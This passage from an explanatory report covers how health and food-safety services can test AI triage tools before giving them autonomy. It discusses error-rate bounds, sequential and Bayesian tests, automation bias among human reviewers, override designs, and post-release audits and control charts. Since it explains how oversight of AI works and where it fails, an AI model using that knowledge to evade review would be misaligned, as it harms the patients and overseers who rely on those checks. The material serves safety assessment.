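where d is the share of dangerous cases that exactly one of them misses. The factor of 6.2 gives an equally good tool an 80% chance of passing and a tool that is worse by the full margin a 5% chance. If d is 10% and Δ is five percentage points, about 250 dangerous callers are enough. If the tool and the nurses handled separate groups of callers and each missed 17%, the test would need about 700 dangerous callers in each group.

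A five-point margin allows up to 50 extra misses per 1,000 dangerous callers, which is hard to defend when misses can kill. Halving the margin quadruples the sample size needed. A service should also keep the original nurses' results as the benchmark. If it instead allows each software update to be one point worse than the last, ten updates can raise the miss rate by ten points.

Where people make many mistakes, matching human performance is a low standard but may still be a useful one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk because surgery by hand is prone to failure. This argument is weaker for a plant that already holds its corned beef for laboratory tests, since the tool would have to match a much safer process.

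### Repeated looks at the results

A service that checks its results every week and promotes the tool as soon as they look good gives an unsafe tool many chances to pass by luck. Restarting the count of consecutive correct cases after each miss is even worse. A tool that misses 1% of dangerous cases has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. With unlimited restarts, it will eventually do so, on average after about 1,900 dangerous cases and 19 misses.

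The simplest remedy is to plan in advance when to check the record and divide the permitted 5% risk of a wrong conclusion among those checks. With five checks at 1% each, the upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error is 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets a service check the evidence after every case. Suppose a good tool misses 0.5% of dangerous cases and an unacceptable one misses 2%. The service tracks how likely its results would be with a good tool, divided by how likely they would be with an unacceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each dangerous case the tool catches multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each miss multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The service promotes the tool if the ratio reaches 20 and ends the trial if it falls to 1/20.

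A tool with a miss rate of 2% or more then has at most a 5% chance of ever being promoted. A tool with no misses needs 198 dangerous cases to be promoted, compared with 149 in a single test of fixed size. Each miss adds about 91 cases, and the trial ends if the tool misses the first three. Cases should be counted only after their outcomes have had time to appear. An infection from the corned beef can take two months to show, so a lot that shipped last week can't yet be counted as a clean case.

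### Earlier evidence

The tests described so far don't use anything people knew about the tool beforehand. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, and update it with the new results.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) examined a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowered the bound to 0.11%. But when there are no errors to count, the bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. Priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance gave bounds from almost zero to 1.8% on the same data.

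A triage service that assumes the worst about false alarms, even out of caution, will take genuine alarms too lightly. For example, Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3% if they used their best estimate of that rate.

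Safety engineers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who cannot justify a full prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the system meets its design target. The method then uses whichever prior fits that belief but gives the least favourable conclusion. After n cases without an error, the confidence that the error rate is no higher than p is at least

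θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where ε is the design target and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it. Suppose a triage tool has a target miss rate of 0.1% and the service wants 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%. With 90% prior confidence it needs 83 dangerous cases without a miss, and with 80% it needs 173. With 50% it needs 326, slightly more than under the rule of three, although the two kinds of confidence have different meanings. Good reasons for prior confidence are easier to find for simple parts of a system, such as a fixed rule that always sends certain callers to a nurse, than for the AI model itself.

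Evidence from another site also has some value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, so a triage tool with a long failure-free record in one region would still need local testing in the next. The example also assumes the software stays the same, so it does not cover model updates.

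All these calculations are too optimistic if the cases resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests in which one result affects the next. In the extreme case, the system either always fails or never does, so one with a 2% failure rate has a 98% chance of a clean record however long the test runs. Lots from the same slicer in the same week come close to this extreme. If 300 contaminated lots come in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each batch, they provide about as much information as 55 independent lots, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to 5.5%.

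More error-free results can even reduce justified confidence in a tool, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Even a good tool should eventually make an error if its errors are independent, but an unsafe tool tested on nearly identical cases may never make one. If the other evidence is weak, a very long error-free record therefore starts to suggest that the test cases were too similar. Testing across seasons, sites and types of case is a better use of effort than testing more of the same cases.

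### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record predicts on its own. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean cases, there is only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. If a supplier's five previous tools all proved safe, similar reasoning gives the sixth only an 86% chance (6/7) of being safe. Combining such a record with clean test results helps, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the improvement modest.

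The formula gives a 95% chance that the next 50 cases will have no failures, which supports increasing autonomy in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case values for such predictions.

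Small steps let the service stop before a second error, but they do not make the first less likely. Dividing the next 1,000 cases into 20 stages still leaves a 50% chance of at least one error. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that release under uncertainty may be tolerable if feedback afterwards reduces the uncertainty quickly. Food release provides slow feedback, and in triage, feedback from the first error comes too late for a caller who dies at home.

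Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe even one failure in an aviation system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly, provided that someone can check the answers. A triage tool fits this description because a computer can replay a year of calls in hours. But dangerous cases with known outcomes are scarce, and replaying the same 200 heart attack calls a thousand times adds no new cases.

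### Reducing what testing must prove

Direct testing need not provide all the evidence that a tool is safe. This is the best reply to the practical objection these limits raise, that no triage tool will ever be given more authority if proving safety takes tens of thousands of clean cases. Suppose a telephone service will accept one uncorrected miss per 100,000 calls, and 2% of callers are in danger. The table shows how many dangerous cases the tool must handle without a miss as the service adds each measure to those above it.

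| Measure | Highest acceptable miss rate for the tool | Dangerous cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct testing alone | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Narrow the scope to callers of whom 0.2% are in danger | 0.5% | 600 |
| Telephone every caller afterwards and correct 90% of misses in time | 5% | 60 |
| Start with 80% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5% | 5% | 34 |

Narrowing the scope helps only if the service has an archive of dangerous cases from the narrower group. If the cases must come from live calls, finding 600 dangerous callers at a rate of 0.2% takes 300,000 calls, the same number as finding 6,000 at 2%. The service also has to establish the 0.2% rate separately, by following up callers whether or not the tool has rated them.

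The callback cuts the number of dangerous cases needed tenfold because, in Srivastava and Sah's terms, it lowers the probability that a failure becomes harm. If it corrected only half the misses, the tool would need 300 dangerous cases instead of 60. Showing that the callback corrects at least 90% of misses requires 29 of the tool's own errors, all corrected in time, but a good tool makes few errors. Planted errors are easier to obtain, but the callback may catch them more easily than real ones.

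Adding a second safeguard would save another factor of ten only if the two failed independently. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring independence from a clean record. In their example, three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would seem to have a joint failure rate of about three in 100 million per hour. The true rate could be one in 100,000, and a year of testing would probably not reveal the difference. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

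Prior evidence reduces the number of cases required the least here, from 60 to 34, and is the easiest to overstate. With only 50% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 64 cases.

Booking routine GP visits could benefit from all three measures, because a nurse has already screened the callers and someone can ring them the next morning if the remaining risks develop slowly. A narrower scope would exclude callers like the woman with the odd feeling in her chest, so her call would stay with the nurse while the tool gained authority over safer calls.

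## Human review and override

Leaving a call with a nurse protects the caller only if the nurse notices when the tool is wrong, and a service can measure how often nurses catch its errors.

### The misses that remain after review

Let m be the tool's miss rate and s, as before, the share of its misses that the reviewer catches. The share of dangerous callers who get past both is

residual miss rate = m × (1 − s)

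Suppose a tool misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous callers. A nurse working without it catches 80% of dangerous callers, including 80% of those 100, so 20 would get past both. Now suppose she sees the tool's "safe" rating before she decides and catches only 30% of its misses. Then 70 would get past both.

That is still better than no tool, because the nurse alone would miss 200. With a catch rate of 30%, the pair does worse than the nurse alone only if the tool misses more than about 29% of dangerous callers.

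A service has to measure s on cases that the tool gets wrong. In this example the nurse and the tool together catch 930 of the 1,000, so testing her with the tool switched on would give a miss rate of 7%. Multiplying that by the tool's 10% would give 0.7%, a tenth of the true figure.

The nurse's unaided miss rate is a better guide, but it is too optimistic when the same cases are hard for both her and the tool. Ghanem calculates the chance that both miss a case as the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across cases. Suppose half of dangerous callers have typical symptoms, and the tool misses 2% of them and the nurse 5%. Of the other half, the tool misses 18% and the nurse 35%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, whose product is 2%, but both miss 3.2% of dangerous callers. The nurse therefore catches only 68% of the tool's misses, even before its rating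 influences her.

Review can also create misses. If the nurse wrongly downgrades a share w of the tool's correct alarms, the residual miss rate becomes

m(1 − s) + (1 − m)w

With m at 10% and s at 30%, her review adds more misses than it removes once w exceeds 3.3%.

### Automation bias in experiments

The fall from 80% to 30% is invented, but a breast screening study found a similar one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced readers from the NHS screening programme to read 60 mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

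False marks did not harm readers' performance in this way. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the AI and 21% without it. A reader can inspect a marked area and dismiss the mark, but she has no such area to check when the mark is absent. A "safe" rating on a triage line is more like an absent mark than a false one.

Taib and colleagues advise suppliers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false marks. But cases with more marks take longer to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The size of the drop in sensitivity is uncertain because the researchers chose cases with many AI errors, including 14 missed cancers out of 40, and because everyone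 read the cases unaided first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

An earlier experiment tested wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, nobody read the mammograms unaided for comparison, so part of the drop in accuracy could reflect harder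 cases.

In two randomised trials, doctors received faulty advice from a language model. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's advice unaltered, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

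The mean score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

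The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal may work less well on a model's natural mistakes than on planted ones, because other models are more likely to make the same natural mistakes.

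Showing the tool's reasons is a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A second nurse who reads the first nurse's rating before forming her own could therefore be misled in the same way.

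*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them, so the share that matters for review is 12 of 120, or 10%, which is still far lower than in the mammography experiments. Reader experiments with many planted errors show that people are susceptible to wrong AI answers, but they do not give the value of s for a particular triage line.

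A more accurate tool may also make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose an upgrade halves a triage tool's miss rate from 10% to 5%, but nurses come to trust the tool and the share of its misses they catch falls from 80% to 30%. The combined miss rate then rises from 2% to 3.5%. A service therefore has to measure its reviewers' performance again after each upgrade.

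### When people and AI do worse together

AI assistance can be useful despite automation bias. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. But a person who does better with a tool than without it can still do worse than the tool alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. In tasks that required a choice from a fixed set of options, as triage does, the shortfall was 0.27.

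The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

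Later work has mostly confirmed the shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

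In one medical trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial that gave physicians the AI's opinion either first or second. Physicians did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

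These averages do not settle how to review triage decisions, because most of the scores measure overall performance, and a missed heart attack matters far more than an ambulance sent unnecessarily. A nurse could lower a tool's overall accuracy by raising many false alarms and still save lives. The results do count against letting the weaker party freely overrule the stronger one, both to raise and to lower a case's urgency. They also favour dividing the work, since experiments in the 2026 analysis that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, though the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. On a telephone line, the nurse might ask about the symptoms while the tool checks the caller's medical history.

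### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also lose the ability to work without the tool. The main evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez examines in detail. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

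The study did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports another possible explanation, that the number of procedures rose and the doctors were more tired. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question and treats this one as an early signal.

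If the effect is real, it matters most when a service lowers a tool's autonomy level and returns cases to its staff. Suppose the nurses' unaided sensitivity had fallen by the same proportion as in Poland, from 80% to 63%. Of 1,000 callers with dangerous conditions, they would miss 370 instead of 200. Nobody has shown that this happens in telephone triage, but nurses who hear only the calls that a tool escalates get less practice with ordinary ones.

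Ghanem recommends scheduling regular unaided practice, and Sánchez proposes auditing unaided performance. Such audits need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting another six-point fall, endoscopy centres would need about 820 unaided procedures before the change and 820 after. Detecting a fall from 80% to 63% on a triage line would take about 107 dangerous calls in each period. Switching off a useful tool for live callers would expose them to extra risk, so recorded or simulated calls are better for these audits.

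### Five ways to arrange an override

Override designs differ in when the reviewer sees the tool's rating and what she may change. Suppose a service handles 10,000 calls a week, of which 200 are dangerous. The tool rates 3,000 calls urgent, including 180 of the dangerous ones, and rates the other 7,000 safe, including the remaining 20 dangerous ones. Checking a visible rating takes a nurse one minute, and rating a call from scratch takes four. She catches 30% of the tool's misses when she can see its rating and 80% when she can't. When she sees the rating, she also wrongly downgrades 3% of the tool's correct alarms.

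| Design | Dangerous callers rated safe each week | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 |
| Approval of every rating before it takes effect | 19.4 | 167 |
| Veto within a time limit, if nurses open one rating in five | 19.9 | 33 |
| Override only towards more caution, with every "safe" rating checked | 14 | 117 |
| Independent rating of every call, with the higher rating standing | 4 | 667 |
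| Review on request, if 200 callers ask, including two of the 20 | 18.4 | 13 |

**Approval before action** stops errors that the reviewer can recognise from the information she has. In this example it has almost no net benefit, because her wrong downgrades offset most of the misses she catches. When volume is high, each case gets less attention, and every case has to wait for review. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that false positives can overload reviewers, and propose focusing extra checks on findings where a mistake would do the most clinical harm.

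**Letting nurses veto ratings within a time limit** stops glaring errors without holding up every case. As volume rises, nurses open fewer ratings before the limit expires, and the rest take effect without review. This is tolerable if the default action is cautious. A nurse can recall an ambulance two minutes after it leaves, but a caller whom the tool has told to rest may hang up before a nurse can correct the advice.

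**Override only towards more caution** lets the nurse raise the urgency level but not lower it, so she cannot cancel a correct alarm. This leads to more false alarms, because neither the nurse nor the tool can remove the other's. If she raised the urgency level for one in 20 of the callers with harmless conditions whom the tool had rated safe, the service would make about 350 extra urgent responses a week. At the corned beef plant, the same rule would let a manager hold a batch that the tool had cleared, but not ship one that it had held. The argument for this design is based more on arithmetic than on trials, and it is weaker when ambulances are scarce.

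**Independent reading** requires the nurse to record her own rating before she sees the tool's, so that a "safe" rating cannot influence her. In the example, it leaves by far the fewest misses, but it takes 667 hours, about as much work as running the line without a tool, and the nurse's own false alarms add to the tool's. Restricting it to calls that the tool has rated safe would save time but defeat the purpose, because she would know the rating as soon as the call reached her. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that sorting mammograms with AI in advance changes the share of cancers in a radiologist's list and may unconsciously shift her threshold. The paper also describes using AI as one of the two independent readers in double reading, which saves time because double reading already uses two readers.

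Recording a reviewer's first answer is not enough to prevent false reliance on the AI if the reviewer can then change it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

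When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. The rate was 35% (8 of 23 cases) when the physician thought a cited source supported the AI, and 92% (23 of 25) when none seemed to. The groups are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the gap is large. A triage service should therefore act on the higher of the two original ratings until someone resolves the disagreement.

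**Review at the patient's request** stops errors that the caller can recognise, such as when the tool misunderstood her description of the pain. It adds little work, since few people ask. But a caller who believes she is safe has no reason to request a review, and one who does not know that software made the decision may not realise that she can. If many callers do ask, the requests form their own queue, and the most worried callers are not necessarily those in most danger.

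A service can use a different design for each action. The telephone line could use a veto for ambulances and independent reading for the few calls that it might end with advice to rest, and any caller could ask for a nurse.

### Whether human review should be mandatory

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that no autonomous diagnostic system should produce a final result that nobody can review. They call human override a structural requirement and want health services to check for it before buying a system. They say a patient or clinician must be able to request professional review before anyone acts on the result, however accurate the system is.

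Brown and Yamoah take their examples from sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places without radiologists. They report that patients are not told that an AI has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a person to check it. Someone whom the software wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others. In Ghana, mobile phone chatbots advise people who may have no contact with a clinician before deciding whether to seek care. Better accuracy would reduce these errors but would not give patients a way to challenge them.

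The opposing argument is that required review often becomes a formality. The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the checking required by rules for human oversight of government algorithms, and that these rules can then lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Ghanem makes a similar argument about volume. He hypothesizes that when there are many cases, people who approve every action will catch fewer errors than people who audit a sample of actions within strict limits. The hypothesis would fail if reviewers maintained their catch rate as volume rose.

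The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Brown and Yamoah ask for a way to obtain review, but do not require anyone to approve every case. Ghanem objects to routine approval at high volume, but his own rule requires approval for severe or irreversible actions when there is time for it. His criticism does not apply to a patient's right to request review, because a reviewer who receives a few contested cases has time to examine them. Staffing is a harder problem, because services often adopt this software when they have no specialists. Brown and Yamoah leave the feasibility of review in such places to future research, and they also describe their principles as hypotheses.

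Ghanem's prediction is also harder to meet when errors are irreversible. An auditor who re-rates a random tenth of calls and catches 80% of the misses among them finds 8% of all misses. A nurse who approves every call and catches only 30% of the misses finds far more, and she finds them before the caller hangs up. Unless the auditor works within the correction window, the 8% are found too late to help those callers. The audit's advantage is that it can reveal a recurring fault that the service then fixes.

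Mandatory approval makes most sense when cases are few, there is time to examine them, and the reviewer has evidence that the tool lacks. The corned beef plant meets all these conditions, since the manager has one lot a day to review and a laboratory culture to read. Mandatory approval makes least sense when a nurse has ten seconds per call and only the information the tool had, particularly if the tool is already more accurate than she is. But even if her approval is a formality, that does not show that the tool is safe without it. If a telephone service cannot staff an effective review of send-home decisions, it should keep those calls with nurses from the start.

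Ghanem counts a review as oversight only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information, independence and power to stop the process, which are also what a signature needs to carry real authority. He also requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the tool's.

Override rates are a poor substitute for checking these conditions. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept the tool's ratings uncritically, but it may also mean that the tool is accurate or the cases are easy. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would overrule only 20 of 7,000 "safe" ratings, or 0.3%, and one who caught 30% of the misses would overrule six, or 0.09%. If the second reviewer also overruled some correct ratings by mistake, that could easily hide the difference.

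The service can directly measure how often reviewers catch wrong "safe" ratings by planting calls with known answers. About 80 such calls, each with a wrong "safe" rating, would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 30% to within ten percentage points. Ghanem also recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert. If this works, the measured catch rate will hold only as long as the service keeps planting them.

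## Monitoring after release and withdrawing authority

A service can count how often nurses overrule a triage tool only while nurses see its ratings. Once the tool sends callers home by itself, the service loses that count and most of its evidence about the tool's mistakes.

### Errors that autonomy hides

When the tool sends an ambulance, the service can learn whether the rating was right because a hospital examines the caller. Usually nobody examines callers who are advised to rest, and they may recover, go to another hospital or die at home without the service hearing of it. The service's records therefore often lack the outcomes needed to check those ratings.

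Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a label being the true outcome of a case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the outcomes of some cases, and gives patient diagnosis as an example. The usual example is bail. A court can see whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if he is free, so detention hides the outcome that risk tools try to predict (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

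A triage line discovers its false alarms but not its misses. Courts have the opposite problem, because they discover mistaken releases but not needless detentions. Child-welfare screening is a closer parallel to triage. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for the cases that staff chose to investigate.

If a service records only false alarms, a manager who adjusts the tool to reduce recorded errors will raise its threshold for urgency, and the tool will miss more emergencies. In the Dutch chest pain data, clinicians would have seen the 691 false alarms during their ordinary work, but researchers found the 40 misses by looking up what had happened to the callers.

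Statistical adjustment cannot easily fill the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If the tool sends home every caller of a certain kind, there are no outcomes for that kind to extrapolate from. Their own method relies on agreement among experts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as filling in a negative outcome when several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case. In triage, the method would assume that callers whom every nurse sends home have nothing serious, so it would record sending home a caller with a painless aortic dissection as a correct decision.

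*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who saw information missing from the data, and derives only a range of possible answers for certain ways of scoring errors. A single answer requires that whether an outcome is visible does not depend on anything missing from the data, and that every kind of case has some chance of being visible. Checking a random sample of cases meets both conditions, provided that the checkers can find out what happened.

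### Audits, linked outcomes and complaints

An audit sample is a random share of the tool's decisions that people check afterward. A nurse might phone some of the callers the tool sent home the day before, and a plant might culture some of the lots the tool cleared. Results arrive within days, but only for the sampled cases.

Linkage matches the tool's decisions with later hospital admissions and deaths. It can cover every caller, but the records take weeks to arrive, and they omit anyone who was ill at home and never saw a doctor. Complaints take even longer, and people complain only if they suspect a mistake. A bereaved family may not know that software made the decision.

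Suppose a tool makes 10,000 "safe" decisions a month and the service audits 5% of them. A fault then raises the miss rate from 1 to 3 per 1,000 decisions.

| Expected number a month | Before the fault | After the fault | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Misses in the audit sample | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Misses outside the sample | 9.5 | 28.5 | 19 |

After the fault, the tool misses three times as many emergencies, but the average number the auditor finds rises only from 0.5 to 1.5 a month. There is a 22% chance that the auditor finds none in the first month after the fault, and a 9% chance that the auditor finds two or more in a normal month. A single month's audit is therefore weak evidence of whether the tool has developed the fault. These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every miss. An auditor who recognised 80% of them would find an average of 0.4 a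 month before the fault and 1.2 after it.

### Faster detection

A control chart tracks results over time and raises an alarm when they go beyond what chance would normally produce. The simplest chart here would raise an alarm in any month with three or more audited misses. It would give a false alarm about once every six years but take 5.2 months on average to detect the fault.

A cumulative chart does better because it carries evidence from one month to the next. It uses the same kind of ratio as Wald's sequential test, starting at 1. Each audited miss multiplies the ratio by 3, and each audited correct decision multiplies it by about 0.998 (0.997/0.999). Whenever the ratio falls below 1, the service resets it to 1 so that years of good results cannot mask a new fault. With an alarm at 27, false alarms are about as rare as before, and the average time to detection falls to 4.2 months.

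Choosing better cases to audit helps more. Suppose 60% of misses occur among the 1,000 "safe" decisions closest to the tool's cut-off. The service could use the same 500 checks to audit 400 of those decisions and 100 of the other 9,000. It would then expect to find 2.4 misses a month before the fault and 7.3 after it.

The table compares these methods, with every alarm set to go off by mistake about once in six years. It assumes that 70% of misses show up in hospital records a month later, and that one miss in 20 leads to a complaint after three months.

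| Source of evidence | Average time to detect the fault | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit, monthly count | 5.2 months | 105 |
| Random audit, cumulative chart | 4.2 months | 85 |
| Risk-weighted audit, cumulative chart | 1.3 months | 25 |
| Linked hospital records, cumulative chart | 1.6 months | 30 |
| Complaints, cumulative chart | 7.2 months | 145 |

Linkage performs well despite the delay because it covers all 10,000 decisions. Its weakness is that most of the 1.6 months is spent waiting for records, and using a different chart would not shorten that wait.

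Risk-weighted sampling is worse than random sampling at detecting a new fault in cases that the tool confidently rates safe. If all 20 extra misses fall among these 9,000 cases, the weighted audit finds only 0.2 more misses a month, compared with 1 for the random audit. A service should therefore keep a good part of its audit fully random. To estimate the overall miss rate from a weighted audit, it must count each miss found in the doubtful group as 2.5 misses and each one in the confident group as 90.

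Boston, Hanson and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) that overall accuracy mostly reflects the frequent, easy cases, so pooled results can hide a fault here too. A triage line would need separate charts for callers with chest pain, back pain and so on, and each chart would have fewer misses from which to detect a fault.

The corned beef plant produces too few lots for these monitoring methods. If it makes one a day, a 5% audit would mean one culture roughly every three weeks. Linking lots to illnesses would take about three months because *Listeria* infections are detected slowly. The plant would do better to test most of the lots the tool clears before they ship.

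### Changes in patients, suppliers and software

A tool's miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the tool. For example, a telephone service may take over a district with older residents, or a plant may buy beef from a new supplier whose cleaning records look the same but whose slicers are harder to clean. This gradual loss of fit between the tool and the cases it handles is called drift.

Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require manufacturers to check a device again when they change its design, but that generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Many generative AI products also run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update on its own schedule. A triage tool could therefore change from one week to the next even if its supplier hasn't changed any of its own code.

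Retraining the tool to correct drift can make it less accurate if its own decisions shaped the new data. Suppose 1,000 people call with vague chest discomfort and 30 of them (3%) are in danger. The tool sends 100 to hospital, including ten of the 30, and tells the other 900 to rest at home. The developers would estimate the risk for this kind of caller at 1% (10 of 1,000) if they assumed that everyone who stayed home was not in danger, or at 10% (10 of 100) if they used only the callers whom a hospital examined.

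The low estimate is the dangerous one because a tool retrained on it sends more of these callers home, which leaves still fewer hospital diagnoses for the next round of training. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this loop. The decision-maker publishes a model, sees outcomes only for cases that score above a threshold, and then publishes another model. The model can also change the population it scores, as when callers learn which answers bring an ambulance. The paper calls training on the accepted cases alone a naive solution.

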